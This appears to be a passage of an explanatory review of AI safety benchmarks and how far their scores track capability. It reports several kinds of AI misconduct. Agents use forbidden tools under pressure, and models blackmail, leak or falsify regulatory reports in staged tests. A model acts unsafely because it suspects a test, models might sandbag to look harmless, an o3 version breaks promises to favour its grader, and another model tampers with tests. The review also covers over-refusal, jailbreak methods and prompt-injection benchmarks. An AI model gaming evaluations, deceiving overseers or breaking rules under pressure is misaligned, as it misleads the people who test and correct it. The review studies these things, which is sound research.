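The DecodingTrust test shows that independence from capability is only weak evidence that a benchmark is good. Nobody could safetywash with it by building a more knowledgeable model, but models that know less score higher on it. On other benchmarks, scores vary too little to be informative. Most models in the study by Ren and colleagues scored close to 100% on MoralChoice, so its 46.7% correlation with capability reflects tiny differences in score.

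Bias benchmarks may also disagree because they define fairness differently. The DecodingTrust score penalises any gap between groups, whereas one of the tests Desai and colleagues used rewards treating groups differently when the context calls for it. The same behaviour could therefore raise a model's score on one test and lower it on the other. Correlations can't show which kind of treatment is fair, so a developer has to decide that before using either test.

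Improvements on Winogender or ETHICS may bring real benefits even if scores correlate highly with general capabilities. If a model that sorts workplace complaints misreads a pronoun, an innocent employee could get into trouble, and a model that fails to notice a moral problem can act well only by luck. But developers would probably get these benefits anyway from more capable models, so better scores are poor evidence of differential progress and a weak reason to fund separate research.

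The advice experiment shows how a benefit from capability can outweigh a bad tendency. Conlon and Schwardmann asked people which way they were leaning before some of them talked to the chatbot. The chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, although most of the 249 researchers surveyed had expected it to push people further in the direction they already favoured. It also made answers more accurate on tasks with a correct solution. The chatbot was sycophantic, but it also gave people useful information. When Conlon and Schwardmann made it more sycophantic, most of the convergence disappeared, so sycophancy still had a harmful effect that neither a preference vote nor a capability test would have measured.

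## Harmful requests, adversarial attacks and dangerous knowledge

Security benchmarks, unlike the advice experiment, assume that someone is trying to make the model misbehave. Agent benchmarks test whether a model does harm while carrying out a task. A recurring problem with both is that a model too weak to carry out a harmful request can look as safe as one that refuses it.

### Trick questions and jailbreaks

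An adversarially robust model keeps working as intended when someone picks inputs to make it fail. Ren and colleagues measured this robustness with eight tests. Some of them use jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. A positive correlation again means more capable models are safer.

| Test | What the model faces | Correlation with capability |
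|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that classifiers find hard | 97.9% |
| ANLI | Reasoning questions that people wrote to fool older language models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | Language questions with typos, swapped words and irrelevant sentences | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Word changes optimised against newer models | 45.8% |
| GCG | Harmful requests followed by a string of text that an algorithm chose | −28.4% |
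| Human jailbreaks | Harmful requests inside templates that people wrote | −31.4% |
| PGD | Photographs with tiny, calculated changes to the pixels | −41.8% |
| TAP | Harmful requests that another language model disguised | −42.8% |

The four tests with positive correlations have right answers that a better reader or classifier will find more often. They were adversarial for earlier models, but for current models they are mostly just hard questions. The typos in AdvGLUE add little, since the ordinary questions behind it already have a correlation of 61.7%. A higher AdvGLUE score that a developer reports as progress in robustness may therefore mostly reflect better reading.

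Better reading does not help in the same way against a jailbreak, because a model can understand a harmful request and still comply. But the three negative correlations for jailbreaks are imprecise. Even if the 26 chat models were independent, only the interval for TAP would exclude zero (−70% to −5%). The results are therefore only weak evidence that resistance to jailbreaks fell as capability increased, though they are good evidence that it did not rise steeply.

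The PGD figure comes from 63 image classifiers that had all been through adversarial training, which tends to reduce accuracy on unaltered images. The negative correlation may therefore partly reflect how much accuracy each classifier's makers gave up for robustness. It does not show what would happen if someone enlarged an undefended classifier.

Ren and colleagues treat the split in their results as a reason to distrust two earlier arguments about whether scaling would solve the problem, until someone has measured the correlation. Some people argued that it would, because a superintelligent system would obviously not fall for trivial tricks. Others replied that optical illusions still fool intelligent people, and that attackers get cleverer too.

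### Fixed tests and attacks that adapt

Ren and colleagues suggest that static benchmarks are easier to use for safetywashing than dynamic attacks. A static benchmark gives every model the same inputs, whereas in a dynamic attack the attacker studies the particular model and keeps adjusting the input until the model fails. Projected gradient descent (PGD), for example, calculates which small changes to an image's pixels would most increase a classifier's error, makes them, and repeats, within a fixed limit on how far any pixel may change.

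The two kinds of test can give very different impressions of the same model. Suppose a model resists 98 of 100 fixed jailbreak prompts. If each of an attacker's attempts has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each failure could do better. A fixed set also loses value once developers train their models on its prompts.

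But this distinction does not explain the pattern in the table, because the three jailbreak tests were fixed sets as well. TAP and GCG are methods for adapting an attack to a model, but Ren and colleagues used transfer attacks, which are prompts already generated against other models. The jailbreak tests differ from AdvGLUE in that a model passes them by declining to help rather than by finding the right answer. The study does not show how capability relates to resistance when an attacker tailors the jailbreak to each model.

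### Dangerous knowledge

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, tests knowledge that could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Its correlations with capability are the most negative in the study: −87.5% for biosecurity, −86.0% for cybersecurity and −81.1% for chemical security.

These figures follow almost directly from the scoring. WMDP is a knowledge benchmark turned upside down, with

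safety score = 100% − accuracy.

The safety score is the percentage of biosecurity questions a model answers incorrectly. If accuracy has a rank correlation of 87.5% with capability, as one would expect of a hard science exam, the safety score therefore has a correlation of −87.5%. A model that answers 70% of the questions correctly gets a safety score of 30%. One that guesses at random among four options gets about 75%, so it looks much safer only because it lacks the knowledge to answer.

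The trend is still concerning because, unless developers intervene, more capable models will probably have more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. WMDP is most useful for testing such interventions. A researcher can try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, then check whether its WMDP accuracy falls while its accuracy on ordinary questions stays about the same. The score is weak evidence of whether a model that has the knowledge would share it.

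### Refusing too little and refusing too much

A model can get a perfect score on a refusal benchmark by refusing everything. Over-refusal benchmarks test for this with harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen program on a laptop. Desai and colleagues found a trade-off between the two kinds of benchmark, which suggests that many developers still make models more cautious in ways that make them less useful.

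Over-refusal, at least, seems distinct from capability. Desai and colleagues applied the relabelling statistic that had counted against BBQ to OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark. The statistic was between −0.62 and −0.52 for reasoning, knowledge and comprehension, so OR-Bench agrees far more with other over-refusal tests than with tests of any of these abilities. A developer who claims that a model has become more harmless should report both its harmlessness and over-refusal scores, since neither means much alone.

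Low compliance with harmful requests can also come from incompetence. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested models with jailbreaks written for ten countries in their own languages. One example concerned a fraud based on the large deposits that tenants pay in Korea. Among ten leading models, the attack success rate ranged from 2.8% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 98.8% for Mistral Large 3. The study also tested 27 models that specialise in a local language, and counted irrelevant or incoherent replies separately from refusals.

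| Local model | Attack succeeded | Irrelevant or incoherent reply | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| CroissantLLM (French) | 8.0% | 62.9% | 29.1% |
| Param2-17B (Hindi) | 24.2% | 72.7% | 3.1% |
| Sarvam-105B (Hindi) | 34.7% | 1.6% | 63.7% |
| EXAONE-236B (Korean) | 45.6% | 3.6% | 50.8% |

Param2 is safer than Sarvam if judged only by attack success, but Sarvam refused about 20 times as often. CroissantLLM looks safest of all, but it scored 21.6% on a general knowledge test where guessing would score 25%. Low capability could also explain part of the negative jailbreak correlations in the 2024 study, since its weakest chat model had half a billion parameters.

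Choi and colleagues then tested whether general ability explains safety among the ten leading models. They gave each model the same knowledge questions in all ten languages. Across the 100 model-language pairs, accuracy correlated with attack success at −0.47, so attacks tended to succeed less often where accuracy was higher. When they subtracted each model's and each language's average, the correlation shrank to −0.03.

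Suppose model A averages 90% accuracy and 5% attack success, while model B averages 80% and 95%. Pooling their results gives a strong negative correlation between accuracy and attack success, even if neither model is any safer in the languages where it is most accurate. Subtracting each model's averages leaves only the variation within each model, where attack success is unrelated to accuracy in this case.

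The −0.47 therefore came from overall differences between models and between languages. The adjustment removes the comparison between more and less capable models, so the result doesn't show that more capable models are no safer. It also left little variation in accuracy, since the average ranged only from 84.4% in Korean to 89.2% in English. Models with similar accuracy can still differ widely in safety. In Korean, the local model A.X-K1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had nearly the same accuracy, at 82.4% and 84.6%, but attacks succeeded against them 90.0% and 45.3% of the time.

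### Agents under pressure

*PropensityBench* reduces the problem of incompetence by making the harmful action easy. Each scenario gives an agent a task and two tools meant to complete it. The instructions forbid one tool and describe the damage it would do. The permitted tool always returns an error, and the agent learns that the error is not its fault. The agent then receives up to 12 increasingly insistent messages about, for example, a deadline, lost revenue, its own replacement or the absence of anyone checking. It fails the scenario if it ever calls the forbidden tool.

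The benchmark has 5,874 such scenarios, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical security, and self-proliferation, which includes an AI system copying itself or acquiring resources. The table shows how often five of the 12 models failed without pressure, with pressure, and with both pressure and a harmless-sounding name for the forbidden tool.

| Model | No pressure | Pressure | Pressure and harmless name |
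|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all 12 | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash look equally safe without pressure, but under pressure one fails about six times as often as the other. Lack of knowledge does not explain the failures, because when asked directly, the models answered in more than 99% of cases that they were not allowed to use the forbidden tool.

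The correlation of about 0.10 between safety and general ability comes from only 12 models. Its approximate 95% interval runs from −0.50 to 0.64, so a fairly strong relationship in either direction is still possible. The effect of the tool's name is more convincing evidence. Renaming the tool nearly quadrupled o4-mini's failure rate, although its abilities and the warning about consequences stayed the same.

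Ability may still have some influence. The agent has to collect information before it can use the permitted tool, whereas the forbidden one needs no input, so a less able agent could choose the forbidden tool because it is easier to use. The two smallest models, with 8 billion parameters each, used the forbidden tool in 38% and 58% of scenarios without any pressure. But Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 37%, and a lack of ability is unlikely to be the reason.

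### The July 2026 audit of agent-safety benchmarks

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined whether four agent-safety benchmarks are interchangeable, using up to 22 models from nine developers. In R-Judge, a model labels records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has planted in the material it reads. AgentHarm gives the agent harmful multi-step tasks. Wang and colleagues measured capability by averaging standardised scores on MMLU and GPQA.

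Their firmest result concerns R-Judge's main score, F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Of the 571 records, 301 (52.7%) are unsafe. A program that labels every record unsafe has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, so its F1 is 2 × 0.527/1.527, or 0.690. Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini recognised 97% of the safe records but had an F1 of only 0.702. Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's success rates on safe and unsafe records, would be 0.5 for the program that labels every record unsafe, the same as expected from random guessing.

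Whether R-Judge appears to measure capability also depends on which score is used. The correlations below all come from the same answers by the same 20 models.

| R-Judge score | Correlation with MMLU | Correlation with GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Unsafe records caught | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Safe records recognised | 0.16 | 0.07 |

The correlation in the last row, between recognising safe records and MMLU, was 0.85 among the first nine models but fell to 0.16 when the panel grew to 20. Similarly, among the first seven models, those that did well at recognising safe records tended to do badly on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, so a small panel can easily produce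 a trade-off that does not exist.

The benchmarks also ranked the models differently, partly because they test different things. Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models (0.89) but recognised only 4% of the safe records in R-Judge, the lowest share. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, however, so a weak model may score better because it fails. InjecAgent results have a similar problem because they depend on how invalid replies are counted. Only 116 of Llama 3.1 8B's 300 replies were valid, and its resistance to planted instructions was 32% among those. It would be 74% if every invalid reply counted as safe and 12% if every one counted as a successful attack.

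Wang and colleagues then compared capability with three outcomes outside the four benchmarks: success on a set of retail tasks, behavior in fictional situations where models could blackmail someone or leak information, and resistance to jailbreaks. They recorded 100 decisions for each model in the fictional situations. They later added newer models to the last two comparisons.

| Outcome | Correlation with capability, original models | After adding newer models |
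|---|---|---|
| Completing retail tasks | 0.60 (20 models) | Not repeated |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 0.08 (21 models) | 0.34 (41 models) |

In the original group, more capable models misbehaved more often in the staged scenarios, but the 95% interval for that correlation runs from −0.85 to 0.09. The interval for the larger group runs from −0.54 to 0.22. Among the 19 new models alone, the correlation was 0.07. Developers may have since trained their best models to behave better, or the first group may have been unrepresentative. There is not enough data to tell, because the interval for the change in correlation also includes zero.

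There is stronger evidence that capability relates differently to task success than to avoiding misconduct. Across the 20 models with both results, capability had a correlation of 0.60 with task success and −0.41 with avoiding misconduct, and the interval for the difference excluded zero by a wide margin. Capability was a fair guide to whether an agent would finish its work, but three models with similar capability scores behaved very differently: o3-mini avoided misconduct in 99% of decisions, Grok 4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%. The correlation between capability and avoiding misconduct also varied by developer, ranging from 0.71 for Anthropic's models to −1.00 for Mistral's, though these figures are based on only five and four models respectively.

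For jailbreaks, the correlation in the larger group is positive (interval 0.03 to 0.60), which is the opposite direction from the 2024 figures. The two results come from different models and different jailbreaks, so neither looks like a general law about capability and resistance.

One pair of tests, AgentHarm and jailbreak resistance, did agree, with a correlation of 0.72 even after Wang and colleagues removed the part of each ranking that capability predicted. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so this is a good sign that AgentHarm measures that and not just general ability. AgentHarm scores were also unrelated to over-refusal, which makes it less likely that the models that scored best just refused everything. But the interval for the correlation is wide, at 0.17 to 0.97, and two models had no usable AgentHarm result. If both were very safe, the interval would include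 zero.

### Models that recognise tests

A safety score is useful only if the model behaves much the same outside the test, but models can often tell when they are being tested. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) lists some clues that earlier researchers identified, including specialised terms, a tool for submitting answers and an unusually formal tone. According to *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026), small models rely mostly on a prompt's format, while somewhat larger ones begin to use its context. Removing clues from the format may therefore do less to disguise a test from a stronger model.

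If models' recognition of evaluations rises with capability, it could distort the correlations in this field. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that recognition grows with model size according to a power law. Manek (2026) disputes this in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, which found that recognition did not rise smoothly with size among 11 models from three families, and sometimes fell. Recognition and size are probably linked across the whole range of models, but the power law does not reliably predict how well the next model will recognize evaluations.

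Recognising a test is also different from acting on that recognition, and *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) finds that the two can diverge considerably. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where its written reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the other hazardous episodes.

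Suspicion may not have caused that difference, because the most blatant dangers may both look like tests and be the easiest to refuse. If it did, and a later model differed only in suspecting a test in 90% of episodes instead of 10%, the measured rate of unsafe actions would fall from 37.5% to 25.5%. The rate in ordinary use, where the model suspected nothing, would stay at 39%. A developer could mistake this for differential progress, and a study of many models would find a positive correlation between capability and safety that partly reflected skill at spotting tests.

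Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. In one *SayDo* episode, the model reasoned that it was in a simulation where the right answer might be to refuse, then decided that "the eval probably wants the pour done" and poured. A model that believes a blackmail scenario is fictional might likewise play along, which would make it look worse than it is. On a test such as WMDP, a model could deliberately give wrong answers to appear harmless, and its developer would conclude that it lacked the dangerous knowledge.

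Discarding the episodes in which a model voices suspicion would not remove every episode in which it suspects a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found internal activity that distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models it examined, and Manek found that such internal signals were consistently stronger than anything the models expressed. One outside organisation has already declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model said so often that it was being tested.

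## Experiments on what a safety method does to capability

A capabilities correlation compares different models. A researcher with a new safety method needs to know how the method changes a given model, and the correlation may reveal nothing about that. Two made-up examples with four models each show why.

### Why a correlation does not reveal a method's effect

Suppose safety rises in step with capability, and a new method then adds 8 points of safety to every model without changing its capability.

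| Model | Capability | Safety before | Safety after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 30 | 38 |
| 2 | 40 | 50 | 58 |
| 3 | 60 | 70 | 78 |
| 4 | 80 | 90 | 98 |

The entire gain is differential progress, since a developer following the trend would have to add 8 points of capability to get the same improvement. The rank correlation is 1 before and after, because the method does not change the models' order, so someone who knew only the correlation might wrongly dismiss all work on this benchmark as capabilities research.

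Now suppose safety is unrelated to capability, and a method adds 5 points of safety and 15 points of capability.

| Model | Capability before | Capability after | Safety before | Safety after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 35 | 50 | 55 |
| 2 | 40 | 55 | 70 | 75 |
| 3 | 60 | 75 | 40 | 45 |
| 4 | 80 | 95 | 60 | 65 |

The models rank 2, 4, 1 and 3 on safety, so the correlation is 0 both before and after the method. A developer could not raise this safety score just by building a bigger model, but the method that does raise it has a large capabilities externality.

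Whether the method is still worthwhile depends on the version of the rule. Extra capability predicts no extra safety here, so all 5 points of safety are above the default trend, but the method clearly fails a ban on capabilities externalities. If each point of capability adds *k* units of risk and each point of safety removes one, the change in risk is 15*k* − 5, so the method does net harm whenever *k* is above one third.

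Correlations are more useful for predicting whether a problem will shrink as developers build more capable models in their usual way. Ren and colleagues connect this to the "Bitter Lesson", the observation that as computing power gets cheaper, methods that can use more of it outperform methods designed to get the most from a fixed amount. They recommend that safety researchers not work on problems that scaling will probably solve.

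To find out whether a method makes differential progress, researchers need to measure one model's safety and capability before and after applying the method. This fixed-model comparison keeps the model's size, developer and original training the same. A metric that is misleading for comparing different models may work well here, as the Brier score can for calibration. But a fixed-model comparison cannot show whether the next generation of models would have had the problem. Applying one method to models of several sizes gives some evidence on both questions.

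### Early experiments with human feedback

When researchers compare the same model with and without a safety method, they often find an alignment tax, which is the capability lost by applying the method. Adversarial training, an early example, usually makes image classifiers less accurate on ordinary pictures.

Training on human feedback had more complicated effects. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to imitate example replies that contractors wrote, then trained it further using contractors' rankings of other replies. They called the result InstructGPT.

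The contractors preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's replies 85% of the time. InstructGPT also made up information about half as often as GPT-3 when the answer had to come from a supplied text (21% against 41%). It produced about 25% fewer toxic replies when told to be respectful, but did not improve significantly on two tests of social bias.

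InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several standard benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced this alignment tax by mixing in further training on ordinary text, without making the replies less popular with the contractors.

The method's effect on capability therefore depends on the measure. It slightly lowered some benchmark scores, but contractors preferred a model trained this way to one more than a hundred times larger without the training. This is probably because GPT-3 already had abilities that people found hard to use, and the training made them easier to use. A researcher who checked only the benchmarks would have missed this gain in capability. These results don't show how much such research sped up AI as a whole.

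A safety method's effect on capability can also depend on the size of the model. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) found that modest measures such as prompting did not compromise the performance of large models. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) then trained models of up to 52 billion parameters on human feedback. The smaller models did worse on many tests after this training, a loss the paper calls a "severe" alignment tax. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than before when the prompt contained no solved examples, and about as well as before when it contained a few.

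Since the gain vanished when the prompt included examples, the training probably helped the larger models recognise what a question required rather than teaching them new facts. It also made models that specialised in programming better at it, which Bai and colleagues attribute to better instruction-following. They call such gains "alignment bonuses", though under a strict rule against advancing capabilities the gains would count against the method. The researchers also warn that extrapolating from alignment work on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions.

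"Human feedback" covers both training for helpfulness and training for harmlessness. Bai and colleagues collected separate judgements of the two, and a scoring model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance at predicting the other. It was also far easier to get harmful replies from models trained only to be helpful. When an experiment reports only the combined effect, we can't tell how much of the capability gain came from the harmlessness training.

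Later work found that the tax persisted. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites a study by Lin and colleagues (not the creators of TruthfulQA) in which training on human feedback made models worse at several tasks, including translation and question answering. Model merging, which combines the parameters of different versions of a model, worked better than the other remedies they tried, but a slight loss remained. The survey describes such losses as inevitable, which is too strong given the results for Anthropic's larger models.

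### The safety tax in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and safety training can disrupt it. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the damage in s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model that other researchers made by training an ordinary chat model on worked examples of reasoning.

Huang and colleagues further trained the model on 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses, using one of two datasets. In DirectRefusal, every response has the same short piece of reasoning followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, the responses contain long chains of thought. The researchers then tested the models on 1,000 new harmful questions and three sets of maths and science problems.

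| Version of the model | Average accuracy on reasoning tests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After reasoning training and DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After reasoning training and SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than the chat model it came from. It lowered accuracy by about 0.52 points for each point it cut from the rate of harmful answers. SafeChain lowered accuracy by about 0.24 points for each point of that reduction, but the model still gave harmful answers nearly twice as often as the original chat model.

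These estimates of lost capability are rough. One of the reasoning tests, a 2024 maths competition, has only 30 problems, so the fall from 40% to 30% after SafeChain is a difference of three problems. Huang and colleagues also use the label "harmful" broadly. One of their examples of a harmful request is for a swear word in Spanish.

The loss of accuracy also varied between models. Training on SafeChain lowered a DeepSeek reasoning model's accuracy on graduate-level science questions by only 1 point, but it reduced harmful answers by less than 9 points. A third model, LIMO, lost 8 points of accuracy and gave harmful answers slightly more often than before (30.5% against 29.5%). Huang and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's model lost little accuracy because another DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain responses, so the training text resembled its own reasoning.

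Reasoning length could be another factor, since DirectRefusal teaches a model to think very briefly. However, *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work in which shorter reasoning gave a better trade-off between safety and reasoning. It also describes two kinds of remedy. Some researchers build better safety data, for example by filtering examples written by an existing reasoning model. Others change the training method, for example by freezing the parameters most important for reasoning.

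### Safety scores that depend on capability

A before-and-after comparison can also give a misleading measure of the change in safety. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) examines the effects of fine-tuning a chat model on an ordinary task such as school maths. Earlier research had found that this can weaken a model's safeguards even if the training data is harmless.

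The researchers trained four small Llama and Qwen models on several tasks and asked them 1,840 unsafe questions. Some of the models had learned to treat everything as a multiple-choice or true-or-false question, so they replied to harmful requests with a single letter or word. Llama Guard, the model that judged the replies, labelled many of these unsafe. The measured rate of harmful replies for one Qwen model rose from 27.0% to 48.7% after training on multiple-choice science questions, but some of that rise probably came from Llama Guard's misjudgments. The models' incompetence made them look dangerous, the opposite of its effect on weak models in the jailbreak tests discussed earlier.

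The results also depended on the choice of questions. After maths training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model looked safer than the original on one set of unsafe questions and less safe on another. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always checking whether a model's replies are coherent, and choosing training settings based on how well the model learns its task. Otherwise, researchers may compare safety methods using models that nobody would deploy.

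They applied this approach to SafeLoRA, a safety method. Ordinary LoRA training leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. SafeLoRA estimates a "safe" direction from the difference between a model's parameters before and after its developer's alignment training, then adjusts any additions that depart too far from it. Each cell below gives accuracy on the task, then the rate of harmful replies.

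| Model and task | Ordinary LoRA | SafeLoRA, most accurate version | SafeLoRA, safest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, school maths | 68.5%, 6.9% | 67.8%, 3.2% | 49.7%, 2.5% |
| Qwen 4B, school maths | 72.8%, 8.5% | 79.1%, 6.9% | 78.1%, 6.6% |
| Qwen 8B, science | 77.7%, 5.7% | 75.9%, 9.7% | 67.8%, 6.6% |

SafeLoRA made the first model safer but less accurate, improved the second on both measures and made the third worse on both. Even for a single model, the loss of accuracy depends on which saved version the researchers pick. For Llama, the most accurate version loses less than 1 point of accuracy, while the safest loses nearly 19 and reduces harmful replies by only another 0.7 points. The comparison with ordinary LoRA also unfairly favors the safest versions, because Vishnubhotla and colleagues picked them for low harmfulness but picked the ordinary LoRA versions for accuracy.

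### A newer method that aims to avoid the tax

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, tried to design a method for reasoning models that has no tax. They define the tax as

*T* = max(*J*(θ₀) − *J*(θ), 0),

where *J* is performance on reasoning tasks, θ₀ stands for the model's parameters before safety training and θ for the parameters afterwards. If performance falls from 65 to 62, the tax is 3. If it rises from 65 to 80, the tax is 0, so this definition cannot register a capabilities externality.

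Their method trains a model on safety and reasoning tasks together. At each step, it calculates which change to the parameters would most improve safety and which would most improve reasoning. If the safety change would harm reasoning, the method removes the part that does so. Writing the two changes as vectors *s* and *r*, they conflict when their dot product *s*·*r* is negative, and the method then replaces *s* with

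*s*′ = *s* − (*s*·*r*/|*r*|²)*r*.

Suppose a model has two parameters, with *s* = (3, −1) and *r* = (0, 2). The dot product is −2 and |*r*|² is 4, so *s*′ = (3, −1) + ½(0, 2) = (3, 0). The adjusted update *s*′ retains the useful change to the first parameter and removes the change to the second, which would have harmed reasoning.

The correction guarantees that a very small step will not reduce performance on the reasoning tasks used to calculate *r*. Real steps are larger, so they can still cause some loss, and the guarantee does not cover abilities that those tasks don't test. The table shows averages over several safety scores and over five tests of maths, coding and knowledge.

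| Model size | Safety before | Safety after | General ability before | General ability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 31.0% | 82.7% | 45.9% | 47.4% |
| 7 billion | 44.0% | 92.8% | 65.5% | 64.8% |
| 14 billion | 60.8% | 94.3% | 73.4% | 73.8% |

(Sun and colleagues give the 14 billion parameter model's starting safety as 65.8%, but its individual scores average 60.8%.)

The safety gains are far larger than the changes in ability, so the method beats any plausible default trend on these tests. But it still slightly reduced ability. The middle model's average fell by 0.7 points, and its score on one coding test fell by 6 points. When Sun and colleagues applied the method to DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, its score on the MMLU knowledge test fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

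Five rival safety methods also reduced the 7 billion parameter model's general ability by only 2.0 to 5.6 points, far less than the 31 points s1.1-32B lost under DirectRefusal. The models and tests differ, but the comparison suggests that DirectRefusal is an unusually destructive way to make a reasoning model safer.

The general ability scores may also understate the loss from safety training, because the method includes extra training on maths and coding that may itself raise ability. When Sun and colleagues left out this reasoning data, the 7 billion parameter model scored 2.5 points lower on a maths test and 3.6 points lower on a coding test. Comparing the model with a control that received only the reasoning training would show how much ability the safety training removed. The mathematical argument for the method uses this comparison, but the main tables compare each model with the same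 model before training.

Standard ability tests also miss over-refusal, which is when a model refuses harmless requests. The version of the 7-billion-parameter model that scored 92.8% on safety refused 47.7% of harmless requests in over-refusal tests, up from 4.7% before training. Adding harmless requests to the training reduced this to 22.3%, with a small loss of safety. For a user whose innocent question sounds dangerous, over-refusal is a much bigger problem than a drop of a point or two in maths scores.

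### What capability training does to safety

Researchers can also reverse the experiment by training a model for capability and measuring what happens to its safety. Huang and colleagues found that reasoning training raised the rate of harmful answers from 16.7% in the original chat model to 60.4% in s1.1-32B. DeepSeek's model and LIMO, trained from the same chat model, reached 50.7% and 29.5%. All three became more capable, and those that gained more on science questions gave harmful answers more often, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

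In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a single reinforcement learning run. The run aimed to improve capability and included no safety training. During such a run, an automated grader scores the model's work. The researchers wanted to know whether the model increasingly did what it believed the grader rewarded, even when users or developers wanted something else.

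It is hard to observe whether a model follows its grader or its developer, because the grader usually rewards what the developer wants. The researchers changed the model's beliefs by training copies of it on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy might learn that OpenAI's grader rewards single quotation marks in code while the company's leaders want double ones, and another copy would learn the reverse. If each copy then uses the style it associates with the grader, the model is following what the grader rewards over what the leaders want.

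The documents must give the parties opposing preferences, because in early trials, when they described only one party's wishes, models often inferred that the other parties wanted the same thing. Højmark and colleagues also tested their method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders. The method usually identified which party a model had been trained to please, though it did poorly with the model trained to please users.

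On average across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, though the increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. There was little change in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leaders. This makes it less likely that later versions were just better at absorbing the documents.

Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty instead of coding style. In one test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but can't finish the task without it. The last column shows the difference in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), because percentages close to 0 or 100 have little room to change.

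| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and much less honest otherwise. If a researcher tested both versions only when they held that belief, promise-keeping would appear to improve from 76% to 91% during training. The same training would look harmful if the researcher tested them only under the opposite belief. In a second test, where the model could falsify reports to regulators, its belief about the grader also had a much larger effect on the late version.

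Following one training run rules out many differences between developers and model families as explanations, but not every alternative. Greater capability may have made the model more sensitive to the grader, or the grader's rewards may have taught it that sensitivity directly. If the rewards were responsible, a developer could raise capability in some other way without the same effect. A second experiment supports the role of rewards. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks where it could earn reward by tampering with the tests. On short programming problems, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 33 percentage points for the original model and 86 for the retrained one.

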